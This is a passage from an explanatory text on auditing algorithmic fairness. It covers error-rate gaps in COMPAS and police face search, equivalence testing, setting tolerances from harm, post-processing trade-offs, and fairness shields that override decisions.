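A monitor with a tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would pass this system. The largest TPR gap in the table is under one point. The FPR gap between Black and white people is 5.5 points, and even the gap between Black women and white men is 9.9. Yet a search for a Black person who is not in the database is more than 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person who is also not in it.

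The rates of *correct* results are 94.5% for Black people and 99.96% for white people. If we divide these instead, the ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, whereas the ratio of the error rates is 0.007.

The figure of 100 is very uncertain. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate, as it would be if one volunteer's images caused all the false matches. If their true rate were 0.12%, the ratio would be about 46. For white men, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The difference between the rates is much better established, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 8.4 percentage points.

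These standard errors are also larger than the simple formula for independent searches would give. The FPR for all 3,914 searches is 2.7%, and that formula gives a standard error of 0.26 points. The laboratory reports 0.5 points, probably because each volunteer contributed about ten images and a face that is confusing in one image tends to be confusing in the others.

When error rates are low, a small difference can still be a serious disparity, and a large ratio can be trivial. Rates of 0.04% and 0.01% have a ratio of four but differ by only three people in 10,000. An auditor can guard against both problems by flagging a gap when the ratio exceeds a limit and the difference also exceeds a small minimum, such as half a percentage point. For rates nearer 50%, as with COMPAS, the difference alone is usually enough.

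The National Physical Laboratory's definition of an equitable system combines the questions of size and certainty. It counts a system as equitable if the groups' rates do not vary, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it is inconsequential for the people affected. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample. In this test, at a cut-off of 0.85, the FPR was 1.2% for Black women, 0.4% for Asian men and 0.0% for the other four combinations of sex and ethnic group. The laboratory judged this variation too small to be assessed as significant, so by the second condition the system would be equitable at that setting. With 4,000 volunteers and the same rates, the laboratory might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

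The third condition requires us to know who is affected. A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the picture, though the two usually belong to the same group. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a cut-off of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest numbers, the shares became 9% and 29%. The FPR gap was the same in both calculations, so we can't work out from the gap alone how many innocent people from each group will come under suspicion.

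*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They first raised the cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change the next month after forces complained. The actual FPRs in use are unknown because the authorities would not disclose the current cut-off, and because the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, which gives each search more chances of a false match.

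The Home Office has bought a replacement, which had an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 100% in every group over a range of cut-offs, according to Biometric Update. That is a large improvement, but a group with no false matches in 1,000 independent searches could still have a true FPR of up to about 0.3%.

### Three verdicts

Once ε is fixed, the auditor compares it with the whole interval for the gap. If the interval lies entirely between −ε and ε, the gap is acceptable. If it lies entirely outside that range, the gap is too large. If it includes ε or −ε, the data do not settle the matter. The 95% intervals already calculated give these verdicts:

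| Gap | Interval, in points | ε = 1 point | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, FPR | 18.2 to 24.5 | too large | too large | too large | undecided |
| COMPAS, TPR | 16.0 to 23.5 | too large | too large | too large | undecided |
| COMPAS, FPR after about one month | 9 to 34 | too large | too large | undecided | undecided |
| Face search, FPR, Black and white | 2.5 to 8.4 | too large | undecided | acceptable | acceptable |

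COMPAS fails at any tolerance in common use. An auditor would have to accept a gap of about 16 points before either verdict changed. Whether face search passes depends on the choice of ε, so it is dangerous to copy a tolerance from a paper about recidivism scores.

A monitor that checks after every case needs a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence interval. When a system's gap is close to the tolerance, the audit often stays undecided for a long time.

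### Who has to prove what

While the data are inconclusive, whether the system stays in use depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove that the gap exceeds ε, the system stays in use in the meantime. That rule benefits an operator who keeps poor records, because poor records make the gap harder to prove.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least ε in one direction or the other, and the operator has to disprove this. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for the claim that the gap is ε or more and one for the claim that it is −ε or less. The operator passes only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

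This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −ε and ε. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because an unacceptable gap is too large in only one direction. Only one of the two claims is then true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. Drug regulators use the same method for generic medicines, whose makers must typically show that the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original drug's lies between 80% and 125%.

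For COMPAS, the 90% intervals are 18.7 to 24.0 percentage points for the gap in false positive rates and 16.6 to 22.9 for the gap in true positive rates. Northpointe could have passed only if the county had accepted gaps of about 24 points.

Equalized odds requires both gaps to be acceptable, so the operator must pass a test for the TPR gap and another for the FPR gap. Unlike the search for violations, this needs no Bonferroni correction. An unacceptable system has at least one gap of ε or more, and it passes the test for that gap at most 5% of the time, so it passes both tests at most 5% of the time.

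The method demands a lot of data. If both groups have an FPR of 30%, the number of people with Y = 0 needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is:

| Tolerance | People with Y = 0 in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,440 |
| 2 points | 9,000 |

With a real gap of five points and a tolerance of ten, the operator would need about 1,080 settled cases instead of 360. At a hundred settled cases a month, Broward County could show that a gap is below ten points in under four months, but showing that it is below two points would take more than seven years. A small group may never produce enough cases, and an operator could fairly object that even a perfectly fair tool would fail. A county might therefore allow provisional use for a fixed period, then require proof that the gap is within the tolerance. The stricter rule makes most sense where a wrong flag does grave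 harm and the operator controls the records.

Reversing the burden of proof does not make up for a badly chosen tolerance. The 90% interval for the face-search gap is 3.0 to 7.9 points, so with ε = 0.1 (10 points) the operator would pass the equivalence test and could advertise the result.

### Choosing ε from the harm

We can set the tolerance by running Chouldechova's sentencing calculation backwards. If we decide how much extra harm the average blameless member of one group may suffer, then

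ε = largest acceptable average harm / harm of one wrong flag

Suppose a county decides that Black defendants who would not re-offend should spend on average at most three days longer in jail than white defendants who would not. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, the largest allowed gap in false positive rates, ε, is 3/30, or 10 percentage points. If a flag adds a year, ε is 3/365, or about 0.8 percentage points. No statistical method can determine the three-day limit, but a county commission can debate days in jail more sensibly than a value of ε.

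The number of people affected matters too. ProPublica's file contains about 1,400 Black defendants a year with no new arrest, so a ten-point gap means that about 140 more of them are wrongly flagged each year than would be at the white rate. Wilding and Boffey put the number of face searches between 2018 and 2024 at over half a million. If 50,000 of those were for Black people who were not in the database, a gap of 5.5 points would have meant about 2,700 extra searches with a false match.

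The basic tolerance ε should depend on the harm per person, not on the total number of extra wrong flags. If the limit were 20 extra wrong flags a year for each group, the tolerance would be 1.4 percentage points for a group of 1,400 but 40 points for a group of 50, so members of the smaller group would have far less protection. The total is a reason to tighten the tolerance for systems that screen very many people.

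The TPR and the FPR can have different tolerances, because missed cases and false alarms do different amounts of harm. If missing a disease is ten times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary follow-up test, a tolerance of ten percentage points for the FPR corresponds to one point for the TPR. Showing that the groups' TPRs differ by less than one point would take more than 15,000 ill people in each group if both TPRs are 90%. A hospital with fewer should report that it cannot yet tell whether the gap is within the tolerance. It should not loosen the tolerance to fit its data, because the tolerance is based on how much harm the errors do.

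### Tuning the monitor by simulation

The smoothed monitor has a second setting, the number κ of imaginary cases. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing both κ and ε by simulation. They generated 2,000 rounds of applications for university seminars, with 100 applicants each, and tried four ways of allocating places: first come, first served; at random; by qualification; and by a rule designed to keep men's and women's acceptance rates equal. They counted the monitor's alarms for demographic parity.

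With ε = 0.1, the random rule set off about six times as many alarms as the gender-balancing rule at κ = 30, and 187 times as many at κ = 80. The researchers recommend choosing settings that give the desired contrast between the simulated rules. At κ = 54 and ε = 0.085, even the balancing rule set off 1,031 alarms over 2,000 rounds.

This striking contrast is a questionable target. A random draw gives men and women the same chance of a place, so most people would call the alarms it triggers false. A ratio of 187 also doesn't measure how often the monitor would catch a university that really discriminated, and the ratio can grow simply because alarms under the balancing rule become very rare.

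A better approach is to compare false alarms with the delay in detecting a gap we care about. For groups of equal size we can estimate both without a simulation. The smoothed gap exceeds ε when the difference between the groups' numbers of hits exceeds ε × (n + κ). In a fair system that difference moves up and down at random, with a variance of v = 2p(1 − p) for each pair of cases, while the limit starts at εκ and rises steadily. A standard result for random walks puts the chance of *ever* crossing the limit, in either direction, at no more than about

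2 × exp(−2ε²κ / v)

For ε = 0.1 and FPRs near 30%, this gives:

| κ | Chance of ever raising an alarm, no gap | Same, with an acceptable gap of 5 points | Cases per group to detect a gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | up to 48% | up to 50% | 30 |
| 80 | up to 4% | up to 16% | 80 |
| 100 | up to 2% | up to 10% | 100 |
| 150 | up to 0.2% | up to 3% | 150 |

False alarms fall exponentially as κ grows, but the detection delay grows only in proportion to κ. This helps explain the jump from 6 to 187. It also makes the κ of 100 in the COMPAS replay look sensible, since that value delays detection of a 20-point gap in Broward County by about a month.

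The table assumes that both groups have the same number of cases, and smoothing can cause more false alarms when the group sizes differ. An auditor should therefore simulate streams with the group sizes and base rates they expect, including some with no gap, some with a gap just below the tolerance and some with a gap they must not miss. For each κ, they can count how many streams of the first two kinds ever set off an alarm, and measure how long streams of the third kind take to set one off.

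Throughout this exercise, ε should stay at the value set by the harm calculation. Raising ε also reduces the number of alarms, and Baumeister and colleagues treat it as one more setting to adjust, but some of the lost alarms would have been for gaps that the county had decided were unfair.

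## What can be done once a gap is found?

If a tool's gap is too large, its operator can improve the predictions or adjust the flags after the model produces them. Adjusting the flags, known as *post-processing*, needs no retraining, so even a county that bought its tool from a vendor can do it. Hardt and colleagues worked out which error rates post-processing can achieve.

### Which error rates are within reach

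Plot each group as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical. Suppose the county knows each defendant's race and flag but not the score. In each group it can keep existing flags with probability a and flag other people with probability b, which gives these rates:

new FPR = a × FPR + b × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = a × TPR + b × (1 − TPR)

As a and b range from 0 to 1, the reachable points fill a four-sided region. Its corners correspond to flagging nobody, flagging everybody, keeping the original flags, and reversing them. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap.

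The expected loss from errors is a linear function of the two rates, so a corner of the overlap always minimizes it. For COMPAS, the only useful corner apart from flagging nobody or everybody has a false positive rate of 38% and a true positive rate of 62%. To reach it, the county would randomly cancel 14.5% of Black defendants' flags (about 316 of 2,174) and randomly flag 19.4% of white defendants with low scores (about 311 of 1,600). Few courts would accept random selection when it can send people to jail.

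Using the scores gives better results, because the county can change the flags of people near the cut-off rather than people chosen at random. The separate cut-offs worked out earlier, 3.2 for white defendants and 5.1 for Black defendants, give both groups an FPR of about 32% and a TPR of about 63%.

When a model outputs scores, the combinations of TPR and FPR a group can reach lie between its ROC curve and the diagonal. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, which one cut-off per group can achieve if the scores are fine-grained. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and FPR in every group, and the curves may not meet at a useful point. The best common point then lies on the lowest curve, and groups with higher curves need two cut-offs each. The rule flags everyone above the upper cut-off and nobody below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

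Hardt and colleagues also prove that adjusting the best possible score gives the best rule that satisfies equalized odds, so retraining would not improve on it. If the score is only close to the best, the adjusted rule is also close to the best, but adjustment does not make a weak score more accurate.

### What it costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested five lending rules on the credit scores from 2003. Their imaginary lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so it loses about 4.6 times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one (82/18).

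| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the lender can predict repayment no more accurately for any group than it does for the group with the lowest ROC curve. Under equal opportunity, the lender can keep using its more accurate predictions for white borrowers.

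These figures are only illustrative. The data count a default on any of a person's accounts, and an 18% chance of such a default corresponds to about a 2% chance of default on a new loan.

### Using race in the decision

Post-processing treats people with the same score differently because of their group. With the cut-offs above, a white defendant with a score of 5 is flagged and a Black defendant with the same score is not. This may be illegal. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) gives hiring as a case where the law often rules out using group membership. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

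Hardt and colleagues reply that ignoring race does not make a tool neutral, since other features can reveal a person's race. This is a reason to use race openly, but it doesn't make doing so legal.

An operator that is not allowed to use race in decisions can sometimes use it in training. In *adversarial debiasing*, for example, developers train the predictor together with a second model that tries to infer each person's group from the predictions, and they penalize the predictor when the second model succeeds. This requires access to the training process, which a vendor's customers rarely have.

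### Making one group worse off

Suppose a lender approves 80 of every 100 good borrowers and 20 of every 100 bad ones in group A, but 60 good and 30 bad in group B. Group B's reachable region then lies entirely inside group A's. Unless the lender approves everyone or no one, the best it can do by adjusting its decisions is to bring group A to group B's rates. It could withdraw 30% of its offers to group A at random and lend to 20% of the group's rejected applicants:

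| Per 100 borrowers | Group A before | Group A after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers with a loan | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Bad borrowers with a loan | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The lender now satisfies equalized odds, but group B has gained nothing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They find it especially hard to justify in medicine, where lowering one group's TPR means missing more cancers in that group. They also think it works against the purpose of fairness research, which is to help disadvantaged people.

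The lost profit gives the lender an incentive to improve, as Hardt and colleagues expect, but good borrowers in group A also lose out in the meantime.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. If every group must have a TPR of at least 70%, the lender can keep its decisions for group A and lend to a randomly chosen quarter of group B's rejected applicants. Group B's TPR rises from 60% to 70%, but its FPR rises from 30% to 47.5%, so the lender makes many more bad loans. If it had a score for each applicant, it could choose the most promising of the rejected applicants and make fewer bad loans.

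Another remedy, suggested in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to require that no group end up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. (The paper has "better off", but only a ban on making groups worse off would prevent levelling down.) *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only models in which no group's performance can improve without another's getting worse, and picks the fairest of those. Neither approach would let our lender worsen its predictions for group A just to match group B.

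The remaining option is to improve the predictions for group B. Hardt and colleagues say that post-processing should be used only when investing in better features and more data is no longer possible. Better data could raise group B's TPR and lower its FPR at the same time, which no adjustment of existing flags can do here.

### Eight evaluations of one tool

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses cut-offs by group, to up to three models in each of eight evaluations. They covered criminal justice, lending, education, health and other fields, and gave 21 model-and-dataset pairs. The main analysis concerns demographic parity, where the tool narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps above 20 points and widened 3 of the 4 gaps below 5 points. A separate run aimed at equalized odds had a similar pattern. In the table,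 each half sorts the pairs by their initial gap on that criterion:

| Gap before adjustment | Demographic parity: narrowed | Widened | Equalized odds: narrowed | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 9 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 to 20 points | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Below 5 points | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Large gaps often remained large even after they shrank. Of the 12 large equalized-odds gaps that shrank, only four ended below ten points, and all four came from the same law school data, which two of the eight evaluations use. For COMPAS, the gap in the logistic regression model fell only from 70 points to 65.

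Very small groups determined many of these figures. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the largest gap always involved one of those groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large demographic-parity gaps shrank. One exception was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had fitted its training records perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on those records worked badly on new ones and widened the gap from 24 points to 36. Cut-offs chosen on records not used in training reduced the gap to under one point.

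Correcting a gap that is only noise can create a real one. Suppose both groups have a true TPR of 70%, and the county estimates each rate from 100 re-offenders. The standard error of the gap is then 6.5 points. If the county shifts the cut-offs to cancel the gap it measures, the true gap afterwards equals the measurement error, about five points on average. The adjustment therefore gives a fair tool a gap of about five points, and reduces a true gap of 20 points to about the same size.

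Besides noise, small gaps grew because ThresholdOptimizer chose cut-offs that gave equal weight to accuracy on both outcomes, which changed how many people it flagged. In one model of farm loans, the share of borrowers flagged as likely to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. When a model flags almost nobody, its true and false positive rates cannot differ much between groups, so flagging more people can reveal or create a gap.

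The same change gave misleadingly good results in consumer lending. Before it, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter. It had previously done so for under 4% of borrowers overall, and only 20% defaulted. If lenders refused everyone predicted to default, they would treat the income groups equally, but poorer borrowers would get far fewer loans.

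An operator should adjust cut-offs only when the whole interval for the gap lies outside the tolerance, and should choose the new cut-offs using cases that were not used to train the model. The operator should then use another set of new cases to check both the gap and each group's true and false positive rates.

### Why combining fair predictors can fail

An operator may also want to correct its decisions while cases are still arriving. Blum and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns which of several predictors to follow can violate equalized odds, even when each predictor satisfies it.

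In their example, one predictor flags nobody. The other makes a mistake in just over a quarter of cases, whatever the person's group or outcome. Both satisfy equalized odds. Now suppose 2,000 cases arrive in this order:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 cases | 250 with Y = 1, 250 with Y = 0 | 500 with Y = 0 |
| Next 1,000 cases | 250 with Y = 1, 250 with Y = 0 | 500 with Y = 1 |
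| TPR of the combination | about 37.5% | about 75% |
| FPR of the combination | about 12.5% | 0% |

Flagging nobody is wrong in 250 of the first 1,000 cases, slightly fewer than the other predictor, and in 750 of the next 1,000. An algorithm that reliably keeps up with the best predictor must therefore flag almost nobody at first and then switch. Its TPR is close to zero before the switch and about 75% after it. Half of group A's cases with Y = 1 come before the switch, while all of group B's come after it. The two groups have the same number of cases with each outcome overall, so the gap comes only from the order of the cases.

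Letting the algorithm use group membership does not solve the problem in general. Blum and colleagues construct another example, with groups of unequal size, in which outcomes depend on the algorithm's earlier behaviour. They find that running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each group can keep the groups' *total* error rates equal. This does not guarantee equalized odds, because two groups can have the same total error rate when one has only false positives and the other only false negatives.

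The proof relies on a worst-case order of cases. *Towards Achieving Fairness in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) shows that approximate equalized odds is possible when cases arrive at random. Its algorithm keeps separate weights on the predictors for each combination of group and outcome. Because the algorithm must decide before the outcome is known, it picks one of the group's two sets of weights at random, with probabilities chosen to cancel the expected gap. How small the gap can get depends partly on how fair the original predictors are.

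Court cases are neither perfectly random nor arranged by an adversary. The practical danger is that if a county switches tools just as the mix of cases changes, each tool could pass its own audit while the combined record shows a gap.

### Shields that override decisions

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a program that sits between a tool and the final decision. The program receives each person's group, the tool's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It is designed to keep the measured gap within a tolerance after a fixed number of decisions, at the lowest expected cost.

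Suppose a company allows a gap of at most ten percentage points between the hiring rates of men and women. It has hired five of ten men and three of nine women, and the last applicant is a woman. Rejecting her would leave rates of 50% and 30%, while hiring her would give 50% and 40%, so the shield must hire her even if the tool recommends rejecting her.

The shield plans earlier decisions by working backwards. It gives each possible final set of counts a penalty of zero if the gap is acceptable and an infinite penalty otherwise. For every earlier set of counts, it then compares the expected penalty of following the recommendation with that of overriding it. The calculation stays manageable because it depends only on the counts, not on the order in which they arose.

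The shields cover demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds. In tests on COMPAS and three other datasets, models without a shield broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. Models with a shield never broke it. For race in COMPAS with a tolerance of ten points, the shield lowered accuracy by about one point under demographic parity but by 18 to 20 points under equal opportunity.

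Many of the gaps such a shield corrects arise by chance. The equal-opportunity tests lasted 75 decisions. If the groups are equal in size and half of each has Y = 1, each group has only about 19 people with Y = 1. A tool with a true TPR of 70% in both groups would then show a gap above ten percentage points about half the time. Overriding its decisions makes the rates look equal over the short record but reduces accuracy.

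Decisions can also be fair in every period but unfair over the whole record. Suppose a company rejects all its applicants in one quarter, one from group A and 49 from group B, then accepts all its applicants in the next, 49 from group A and one from group B. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each quarter but 96 points over the two combined. Cano and colleagues therefore offer a *dynamic* shield, which recalculates its plan each period from the full record. It met the limit in every test run, although its guarantee depends on having enough people from each group.

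*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a newer shield that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. Suppose two companies should each get half of the advertisements on a website, and the probability of an override is 4 × (share − 0.5)². If company A has had 60% of the advertisements so far, the shield has a 4% chance of replacing A's next one. If A has had 75%, the chance is 25%.

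If the website chooses company A 65% of the time, this shield's gentle overrides lower A's share only to about 61.5%, where the website's preference for A and the overrides balance. Reaching 50% requires overriding 15% of all decisions in the long run, whichever formula the shield uses. With the right formula, A's share is certain to converge to the target, and the chance that it is outside the tolerated range at any given moment falls exponentially as the number of decisions grows.

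The researchers extended this design to gaps between groups and tested it on COMPAS and two other datasets. The extended design left an average final gap of 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the dynamic shield, but it took about 25 overrides instead of six. These tests measured only demographic parity.

A shield for TPRs requires each person's true outcome soon after the decision, and the 2024 design assumes it is available by then. With COMPAS's two-year window, the shield would override decisions about today's defendants to balance errors made on people screened two years earlier.
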